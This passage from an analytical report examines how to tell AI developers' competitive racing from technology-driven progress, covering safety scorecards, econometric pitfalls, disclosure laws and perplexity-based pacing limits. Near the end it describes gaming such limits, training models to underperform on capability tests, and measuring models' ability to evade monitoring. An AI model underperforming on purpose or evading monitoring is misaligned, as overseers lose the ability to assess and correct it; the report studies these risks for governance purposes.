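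One simple test is whether such retreats come soon after a rival's success. Reviewers or SaferAI judged that four rewritten frameworks had weakened earlier commitments: OpenAI's in April 2025, xAI's that August, Google DeepMind's that September and Anthropic's in February 2026. Two of the four came within 90 days after a rival took the lead on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's followed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's came 75 days after GPT-5.2 Pro. But rivals took the lead so often that 35% to 42% of days between January 2025 and early June 2026, depending on the company, fell inside such a 90-day window. About 1.5 of the four rewrites would therefore be expected to fall in one by chance.

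The timing is therefore not evidence of a reaction. Anthropic may instead have been responding to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it began using internally on the day it published its rewrite. A company may also start redrafting long before it publishes, so the publication date could be months too late to show when a reaction began.

The wording of the rewrites is more informative. Google DeepMind's rewrite added a competitor clause on deployment decisions, and reviewers say Anthropic now pledges to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Like other competitor clauses, these allow the companies to react to rivals but don't show that either has done so.

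### Objections and replies

The most serious complaint is that grades reward paperwork. Stelling and colleagues admit that a company with strong practices and thin documents could score below one with weak practices and thorough documents. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. The Future of Life Institute tries to look past documents by grading benchmark results and real incidents, but concedes that it can't verify companies' claims. This problem matters less than it seems for detecting racing, because if a company's documents always overstate its practices by the same amount, changes in its score can still indicate changes in those practices.

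Scores also depend on who answers the survey. In the unchanged domains, developers that answered both times or neither time fell by an average of 0.24, while SpaceXAI, which stopped answering, fell by 0.62, and Meta, which started, rose by 0.39. Part of both companies' changes is probably due to the survey. Answering gives the graders evidence and is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Another is whether the company endorsed the institute's statement against building superintelligence, so a fifth of that domain's indicators reward cooperation with the grader. But the survey can't explain all of the changes, because Z.ai answered both times and still fell by 0.43, and Meta also published a more detailed framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defends the survey by saying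 it affects discussions inside the companies, and that Mistral objects that the index penalises open models.

Companies can game the grades, too. Signing a voluntary commitment takes little effort, and companies with no framework of their own still gained some credit for it in 2026. To guard against gaming, SaferAI scores "may" lower than "will" and publishes the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so that others can challenge them. xAI's marks dropped when it replaced a promise of outside testing with a statement that it "may" provide outside testers with material. A company can still write promises that it doesn't expect to have to keep. G42, an Emirati company well behind the frontier, came third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose.

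When Stein-Perlman announced a new version of AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he did not "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. That seems fair for comparing companies, but it overrates their usefulness for measuring small changes over six months.

### How well the scorecards agree

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded five of the same developers in late 2025.

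| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) |
| SpaceXAI | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) |

The rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. With only five companies, random rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The rankings differ most on Meta, whose framework describes threats in more detail than its other safety work would suggest. The correlation between AI Lab Watch and the institute's July 2025 edition is higher, at 0.89 across six developers.

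However, some of the agreement among these bodies comes from shared evidence. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

The scorecards agree much less about changes. Between July and December 2025, the institute's panel raised Google DeepMind's grade for its safety framework from D+ to C+. SaferAI lowered its marks on several criteria for the version published in that period, which had dropped the names of the company's oversight bodies and made some danger thresholds vaguer. Both groups assessed the same document using the same indicators, though the institute had also changed its panel. An analyst who wants to know whether a developer is weakening its safety practices under pressure should compare the texts of the two versions before relying on either grade.

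### Whether companies compete on safety

Scorecards could also record competition to be safer. Tegmark hopes the index will drive a "race to the top", in which companies improve their safety practices so as not to be outdone. The best example so far is Meta, which published a fuller framework, began answering the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth.

The other companies don't fit this pattern. The average of the top three was 1.28 points above that of the other five in December 2025 and 1.48 points above it in July 2026, whereas the gap should shrink if low scorers were chasing the leaders. Companies also neglect practices that their rivals have already shown to be possible. In risk governance, such as audits and board oversight, a company that combined the best provisions in SaferAI's sample would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. The companies don't need to invent these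 arrangements, because banks and nuclear operators have had them for decades.

A company that competes on safety could still be racing on capability. Anthropic has come first in every edition since July 2025, and several of the reviewers who put it first in 2026 described it and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

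## Separating racing from progress driven by technical opportunity

Developers spend more and release models sooner when a rival pushes them, but they do the same when the technology becomes more productive. Technical opportunity is how much progress a given effort produces at a given time, regardless of what rivals do. A better chip or training method raises it for every developer at about the same time, so they all speed up and appear to outsiders to be racing.

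### How a missing variable creates a false reaction

To separate the two causes, an analyst can write a developer's effort in each quarter as

*E* = *a* + *βR* + *γO* + *u*

Here *R* is the rival's effort and *O* is technical opportunity. The constant *a* covers the developer's lasting traits, such as having a rich parent company, and *u* covers everything else that affects the developer that quarter. The reaction coefficient *β* plays the same role as *k* in Richardson's equations, and *γ* is how much effort the developer adds when opportunity rises.

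Suppose developers A and B ignore each other. Each spends $8 billion more per quarter when technical opportunity is high, and their spending also varies for unrelated reasons.

| Quarter | Opportunity | A's spending ($ billion) | B's spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | Low | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | High | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | High | 26 | 30 |

Regressing A's spending on B's without including opportunity gives a coefficient of 0.8, as if every extra $1 billion from B led A to spend another $800 million. Including opportunity gives the correct coefficient, zero. A's and B's spending move together in the two low-opportunity quarters and in opposite directions in the two high-opportunity quarters, and these patterns cancel out.

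The error equals *γ* multiplied by the amount that opportunity rises with each unit of the rival's spending. If low opportunity counts as 0 and high as 1, *γ* is 8, and each extra $1 billion from B goes with a rise of 0.1 in opportunity. The error is therefore 0.8, which is the whole apparent reaction in this case. Using B's spending from the previous quarter would not reliably remove the error, because a chip that is productive in one quarter is still productive in the next.

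An analyst who can't measure opportunity can try to remove its effect by subtracting the industry's average spending in each quarter, since opportunity affects every developer. This doesn't work with only two developers, because whenever A spends $2 billion more than their average, B spends $2 billion less. The coefficient relating their adjusted spending is therefore always −1, however they behave.

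### The reflection problem

Economists call this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, considered a researcher who sees people in a group behaving alike and wants to know whether the group influences its members. They may be copying each other, or they may just face similar circumstances. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or both might respond to something else. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell which, no matter how many people and mirrors they watched.

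Collecting more release dates and spending figures will therefore not settle whether AI developers are racing. The analyst also needs knowledge from outside the data, starting with which developers watch which others. Manski (1993) found that inference is impossible without knowing the groups in advance, which is another reason to use documents to choose pairs of rivals before measuring anything.

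A regression of one company's spending on a rival's can also pick up the first company's influence on the rival. Suppose that A ignores B, while B raises its spending by $0.5 billion for every $1 billion increase by A, and that each company's spending also varies by similar amounts for independent reasons. Regressing A's spending on B's gives a coefficient of about 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that A responds to B.

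Manski advises researchers to report the range of answers that credible assumptions allow, rather than make stronger assumptions to get a single number. In the table's example, an analyst might know only that high opportunity adds between $4 billion and $8 billion to A's spending at any given level of B's spending. The reaction coefficient would then lie between 0 and 0.4. This range is disappointing because it includes zero, which would mean A does not react to B's spending, but it is more credible than the estimate of 0.8.

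### Measuring opportunity directly

Drug research is a good place to look for racing, because textbooks often use two companies chasing the same patent as their example of a race. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson tested for racing with confidential records from ten large drug companies, which did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years of spending on individual research programmes. Cockburn describes the work in a chapter of OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999).

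Cockburn and Henderson reasoned that if the companies were racing, a scientific discovery should send them into the new area together, and each company's finds would leave less for the others. To measure opportunity, they identified the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treated each paper as an event that companies might respond to.

They found no evidence of a rush. A company's spending in one year almost completely determined its spending in the next. Its sales of similar drugs had a small effect, and its rivals' spending had none that Cockburn could detect. The original paper's abstract is slightly more cautious and calls the correlation between rivals' spending weak once common shocks are accounted for. Rivals' success also did not leave a company with fewer discoveries to make. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average, measured in important patents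 per dollar, was about 2% more productive itself, presumably because it learned from them.

This is good evidence against simple tit-for-tat spending in drug discovery, but it doesn't rule out racing. As Cockburn points out, a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast opponent may give up. If companies behaved this way, their spending would show little correlation even though they were watching each other. Drug research also offers many prizes, whereas some AI executives expect one very large prize for being the first to automate research.

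The method is hard to apply to AI. It worked for drugs because universities published many of the discoveries that created opportunity, so anyone could date them. Frontier AI developers now keep many of their best techniques secret. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently expects its discoveries to help its rivals, as drug companies' discoveries did, but outsiders can't control for discoveries they can't see. They can date new chips and published techniques, which cover only part of technical opportunity.

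### Comparing leaders with followers

Technical opportunity affects leaders and followers alike, so a difference in how much they innovate may indicate that firms are reacting to rivals. Lerner (1997), in *An empirical exploration of a technology race*, studied makers of computer disk drives and found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, after controlling for technological opportunity, firms' difficulty in raising money, and entry and exit from the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods with many entrants, when watching any single rival should matter less. This weakening makes the racing explanation persuasive, because technical opportunity would not obviously produce it.

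However, a leader may also hold back to protect sales of its existing products. Igami (2013) modelled the same industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that this concern explained at least 51% of the delay between entrants and established firms in adopting new kinds of drive, even though established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to enter first. Igami compares established firms with entrants, while Lerner compares leaders with followers, so both results can be right. But a follower may innovate more than the leader just because it has fewer existing sales to lose.

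A developer with the best-selling AI model has more reason to postpone replacing it than a developer with few customers. Followers also spend less to make the same progress, since they can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. Comparing capability growth would therefore overstate how hard followers are racing. Spending and accepted risk are better measures.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's behavior is better evidence than the followers' of whether firms are racing or pacing. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind moves at full speed until it catches up. The leader moves a chosen distance beyond the state of safety knowledge, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. A follower moving at full speed could therefore be racing or pacing, but a pause by the leader is consistent only with pacing. Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training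 while it held the capability record fits pacing, although one delay doesn't establish a strategy.

### Comparing contested with uncontested work

The most convincing study of how competition affects quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database that scores how well each structure was determined, which let them measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion. They predicted how many citations each of 20,434 structures would attract, using features that scientists could see before starting, such as the organism a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They called this prediction the project's potential.

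Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about four percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to have rival teams working on them at once, a relative increase of over 60%. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects faster and produced lower-quality work on them. But the proteins in these projects might be harder to study, which would lower quality even without racing.

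To separate racing from difficulty, Hill and Stein used publicly funded structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These groups were set up to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and had much less interest in publishing first. About 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If important proteins are harder to work on, they should be harder for these groups too, so subtracting the groups' results removes the effect of difficulty. Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species, because medical interest makes competition over human proteins slightly stronger.

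| Comparison | Time saved | Fall in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary scientists | About 2.5 months | 0.7 |
| The same, after subtracting the structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months | 0.4 |
| Human against other proteins (3.3 points more likely to be in a race) | About 2 months | 0.2 |

Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups as a comparison group. These groups spent longer on important proteins, while ordinary scientists rushed them. Without this comparison, Hill and Stein would have overstated the effect of competition on quality by about 70% and found only slightly more than half of its effect on speed. Omitting a variable can evidently lead researchers to underestimate racing as well as overestimate it.

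The estimates assume that difficulty affected both kinds of scientist equally, and the structural-genomics groups worked on simpler proteins on average. But a survey experiment supports the same conclusion. When Hill and Stein told randomly chosen scientists that a project was very competitive, those scientists planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by determining the structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

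All frontier AI developers compete, so none resembles a structural-genomics group. An analyst could instead compare products within one company. Suppose a developer cuts testing from 40 days to 20 for its coding model, which has several close rivals, and from 40 days to 30 for a specialised scientific model with no rival. Better automated tests might explain ten days of each cut. The other ten days cut from the coding model's testing would be the estimated effect of competition.

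This estimate would be too low if managers took testers away from the scientific model to release the coding model sooner, because the race would then have shortened both periods. It would be too high if tests of coding were easier to automate. Records of which tests the company ran on each model, and who ran them, would help with both problems.

### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and better shocks

Researchers can also look for an event that suddenly changed the rivalry without changing technical opportunity, then compare developers' behaviour before and after it. The releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1 are the obvious candidates, but both also changed things other than the rivalry.

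OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had already built a conversational model, LaMDA, but had let the public try only limited demonstrations. It announced a competing chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT came out. Google could not have developed such a system from scratch in that time, so the main change was in its willingness to release what it had. Fear of OpenAI is a plausible reason, but ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and a company with no rivals might have released one after learning that. Over the following year, ChatGPT's success brought money and researchers into the field, which raised every developer's effort for reasons other than fear of falling behind.

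DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. The competition felt closer because the model came from a Chinese company that many Americans had never heard of. A week later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually direct statement that a company was reacting to a competitor. But DeepSeek also published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, which gave every other developer a cheaper way to build a reasoning model. Alibaba announced its three-year investment plan in February 2025, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the plan was a response to rivalry and how much was a response to the better technical opportunity.

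An event study that relies only on release dates can misclassify a planned release as a response to a competitor. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 11 days after R1, but Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be released in about two weeks. He may have brought other releases forward. Finding out would require OpenAI's release plans from before January 20.

Pauses by a rival are in some ways better shocks, because other developers learn nothing from them about how to build models. But OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which frightened the whole industry. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. Anthropic could therefore have become more cautious because of the break-in, regardless of OpenAI's pace.

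The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote use of chips may prove to be the cleanest shock so far, because it should slow Chinese developers without giving American ones new information about AI. If American developers then accepted less risk or relaxed their schedules, the most likely explanation would be that Chinese competition had been pushing them. However, American companies might rent the chips that Chinese companies gave up, which would raise their own capacity. They may also pay much more attention to each other than to rivals several months behind, in which case a lack of response would be weak evidence about whether American companies are racing each other.

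Internal documents would make all of these tests stronger. The most useful would be two dated schedules for the same model, from just before and just after a rival's release, with the reasons for any change. Evaluators with access to the company could collect these both for launches that moved and for those that didn't. A change to the schedule is more reliable evidence than the reasons given for it, since a manager who wants an early launch anyway may cite a competitor to win the argument.

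### What sped up in 2026

AI progress sped up in 2026, and much of the evidence about why points to technical opportunity. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models' time horizons on METR's tasks had been doubling every four months. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found some abilities still improving exponentially. Time horizons measure what developers achieve rather than how hard they try, so the trend would look the same whether racing or easier progress produced it.

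Comparing capability progress with spending is a little more informative. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, while METR found that the company's capability progress nearly doubled in speed after October 2025. If spending growth did not also accelerate then, each unit of effort must be producing more progress than before. But the spending estimate is an average over three years, so it can't rule out such an acceleration.

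The most likely reason for the improvement is that AI now does part of the research. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

If progress doubled and AI research accounts for a little more than half of the increase, just under half is left for everything else, including more chips, better training methods and any increase in racing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. So the direct contribution of harder racing is probably smaller than the total speed-up suggests, though nobody has measured it.

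These estimates are uncertain. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Asking staff how much AI helps them is not a good substitute. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and framing, and because people generally struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

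AI also helps more with some research tasks than others. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore be raising technical opportunity much more by helping with coding and running experiments than by helping to decide which experiments are worth running.

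AI-assisted research is a common cause that produces a false coefficient in estimates of how developers react to each other. Frontier developers have models of similar ability at similar times, and each uses its own to speed up its research, so their progress would accelerate together even if none of them reacted to the others. Unlike a new chip, which would help them all equally, AI assistance helps each developer by an amount that depends on how good its internal models are and how much compute it gives them. An analyst would therefore need a separate measure of technical opportunity for each developer, such as the share of its research that AI leads.

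### How racing and opportunity feed each other

Developers partly create their own technical opportunity, but the equation treats it as given. Suppose developer A hears that developer B is close to automating its research and responds by moving chips into automating its own. A year later, A's research is more productive, so A invests more because each dollar buys more progress. In a regression that controls for A's current opportunity, this later investment would be attributed to technology, although it began with a reaction to B. Controlling for opportunity as it stood before B's move avoids this mistake, but requires a measurement from that time.

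How strongly developers react to rivals may also depend on technical opportunity. At METR's earlier rate of about 15 index points a year, a developer that lost six weeks fell behind by 1.7 points. At the newer rate of 29, it would fall behind by 3.3, and the gap could be larger if a leader uses its better model to pull further ahead. Developers who care about their position therefore have more reason to respond to a rival than they did in 2024, even if their attitudes haven't changed. A single reaction coefficient for the whole period would average over this difference.

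But faster progress doesn't always strengthen the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing stops being an equilibrium once the risk of disaster is high enough. If capabilities outpace safety knowledge quickly enough to frighten the people in charge, greater technical opportunity could make them slow down. In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, but he has since given the recent acceleration as one of two reasons for wanting to pace the frontier. Analysts should therefore allow the reaction coefficient to fall as well as rise after October 2025, and should expect a wide range for either because there is barely a year of data.

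## Combining the indicators into one judgement

No single indicator can distinguish racing from faster technological progress, so an analyst has to weigh several together. One method, a weighted index, scores each indicator and takes a weighted average. Another is a table that shows the indicators side by side without adding them up. A third, Bayesian updating, starts with an estimate of how likely racing is and adjusts it for each piece of evidence.

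### How weights change an index

Suppose an analyst scores two developers from 0 to 100 on speed and on risk accepted.

| Developer | Speed | Risk accepted | Index with 60% weight on speed | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 66 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 62 | 65 |

Developer A ranks as racing harder if speed makes up more than about 56% of the index, and B does if it makes up less. The analyst can't determine the right weight from the data. Real companies could also swap places depending on the weight. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than OpenAI's, but OpenAI scores lower on the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

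Averaging also hides important differences. With equal weights, A gets the same 60 as a developer that scores 60 on both indicators, although A is much faster and takes far fewer risks.

An index that mixes companies with governments is even harder to interpret. The American rule on remote use of chips is a sign of rivalry between governments, but it may also lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases, which would lower the score for companies' speed. These changes would partly cancel out, so the index might barely move in a year when rivalry between governments intensified. Analysts should therefore report companies and governments separately, and for each group report speed separately from the risk it accepts. If a reader insists on one number, the analyst should also publish the components and show how the ranking changes across a range of weights.

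### Reading the indicators side by side

A table avoids the problem of weights. This one uses some of the evidence from 2026.

| Evidence | Contest | Part of race intensity | Direction | Main other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industry's median release gap hardly changed | Companies | Speed | No change | Developers can split progress into smaller releases |
| Large technology companies raised their spending plans | Companies | Effort | More | Customers' orders |
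| Some outside testers reported getting days instead of weeks | Companies | Risk accepted | More | Better automated tests |
| Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run | Companies | Risk accepted | Less | A comfortable lead |
| The US restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips | States | Reaction to rivals | More | Military security |
| Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails | States | Risk accepted | Less | Leaders sound cooperative at summits |

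Readers may pick the rows that suit them. One safeguard is to set a rule in advance for reaching a verdict. For example, the rule might require two independent rows that agree about the same contest and the same part of race intensity, with no row pointing the other way. Under that rule, the table supports no verdict on companies' risk-taking, because the testers' accounts and Anthropic's delay point in opposite directions. Withholding a verdict is reasonable when the evidence conflicts, but a regulator who has to make a decision may still want to know which way the evidence leans.

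### A Bayesian example

Bayesian updating gives a probability, provided the analyst asks a precise question, such as whether rivalry made frontier developers hurry more this year than last. The analyst estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, then divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. The "no" case has to include years in which the technology simply became more productive, because developers would spend more in those years too.

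The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Evidence | If racing intensified | If it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers raised their spending plans | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A leading developer chose to delay a training run | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Outside testers got less time | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Staff complained of rushed testing | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

Suppose the analyst thinks racing intensifies in one year out of three. The prior odds are then 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by all four ratios gives odds of 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 3 × 2.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

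This answer is too high because it counts the cut in testing time twice, once directly and once through the staff complaints it causes. Suppose staff complain about rushed testing in 80% of the years when testers get less time and in 5% of other years, whether or not racing has intensified. These rates produce the 50% and 20% in the table. But once the analyst knows that testers got less time, the probability of complaints is 80% either way, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The odds fall from more than 2 to 0.9, and the probability falls to 47%.

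Two pieces of evidence rarely overlap this completely. If the staff also said that a manager had blamed a rival's launch, that detail would need its own ratio, because it is much more likely in a year when racing intensified than in one when it didn't.

There are too few past years of AI racing to calculate likelihood ratios from data, so the analyst has to judge them and should give a range for each. With ranges of 1 to 1.4 for spending, 0.3 to 0.8 for the delay and 1.5 to 5 for testing, the final probability runs from 18% to 74%. That is uncomfortably wide to publish, but it shows that better evidence would help most on testing.

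Of the three methods, the table describes the evidence best, and Bayesian updating is best for answering a single question about it. The index is the weakest because the choice of weights can determine the result.

### Expert opinion as a cross-check

Analysts can compare their own judgement with that of an expert panel. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 about 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", the risk that an AI race makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems.

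The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as they were. The estimate fell to about 7% if companies and governments took pragmatic measures. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts seem to think that the harm from racing is comparatively easy to reduce, though the survey didn't define the measures and each expert may have imagined different ones.

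These figures estimate the harm that racing might do, which can change while the intensity of the race stays the same. An expert who thought racing had eased could still raise the estimate because models had become more dangerous. The definition also combines companies with states, and the experts answered before the break-ins and pauses of 2026. The experts may be unusually worried, since some volunteered for the survey and each rated only risks within their own expertise. When they all picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

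The study is also less independent of other evidence than it looks. Its authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about the race narrative, and The Anh Han, who co-wrote the experiment on falling behind. Many of them were also on the panel. An analyst who counted the survey and their papers as separate evidence could repeat the error made with the staff complaints.

For now, the study is most useful as a baseline. In a later survey, researchers could ask how much a particular developer would shorten its testing if its closest rival took the lead, and ask about governments separately.

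### Who could see more

American states are starting to require some disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 1, 2027, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares these laws with two other ways of learning more.

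| Source | Could reveal | Would probably not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Weakened frameworks, new competitor clauses, serious incidents | Hours of testing, reasons for a launch date |
| Illinois audits | Whether a developer kept its published promises, if auditors check this | Delays that staff proposed and executives refused |
| Embedded evaluators | Launch schedules, refused delays, dates of first internal use | Anything at companies that do not admit them |
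| Indicators of automated AI research | How much AI speeds up each developer's work | Whether a rival made the developer automate |

None of these sources covers what governments do, so they would show little about the race between states. The audits will also take time to become useful, because the first will cover a single year and an analyst needs at least two years to see a change.

A federal law similar to one Anthropic drafted could also end the state disclosures just as the records become long enough to compare. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the leaked bill, which would have overridden much of state law.

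Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, could see the most. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants legislation to require them, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. He says the White House accord of September 2026 recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the companies cutting the most corners have the most reason to keep evaluators out.

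Even an evaluator with full access may not be able to publish what they find, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. They could instead publish a likelihood ratio without the evidence behind it. For example, they could say that the company's internal schedules were three times as likely if it was reacting to a rival as if it was not. Outsiders could use that number without learning any secrets, although they could not check whether it overlapped with evidence they had already counted.

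CSET has proposed collecting better data on how far AI has automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop CSET held in July 2025, finds that public evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and that the early transparency laws do not focus on automation. Its proposed indicators include general measures of capability, tests of AI on research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies.

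These indicators would help measure each developer's technical opportunity. But Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle disagreements about how far automation will go, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works. In Bayesian terms, they would assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law). If regulators stepped in whenever testing lasted less than two weeks, a developer in a hurry could test for the full two weeks but assign fewer people to the work.

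OpenAI and Anthropic had a public exchange about this problem in late 2026. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Developers could agree on limits based partly on perplexity and wait to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so a lower figure is better. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

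Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

One problem with limiting loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

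Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. According to the summary in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

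In a subtler version, the model with a perplexity of 4 would learn to give the correct token a probability of one in a million 1% of the time. Its perplexity would rise to about 4.5, although it would predict the other 99% of the text as well as before. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain models to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would still be unclear, such as when a company changes how it splits text into tokens.

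Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore reduce measured speed while increasing the risk that developers accept, which is another reason to report the two separately.

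It is uncertain how much progress a limit would miss, but *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives an estimate for open-weight models. It compares 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held at the frontier, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, but an analyst who tracked only perplexity would see no progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would necessarily carry over to the frontier, especially if developers put all their effort into what the limit didn't cover.

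Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods under a limit and could use them all at once if it ended. They still support the proposal, because it would gain time and developers could improve the standard later.

A measure can also become less informative without anyone gaming it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity was about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, almost three years earlier, because most of the company's progress came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that training compute also captures less and less of what makes models capable. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, yet Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer,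 including some that advanced the frontier.

Kaplan would add three measures to perplexity: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but a developer facing a limit could still train a model to do badly on a capability test. Analysts who study racing should therefore track some indicators that no rule uses, and auditors should not announce in advance which records they will inspect.

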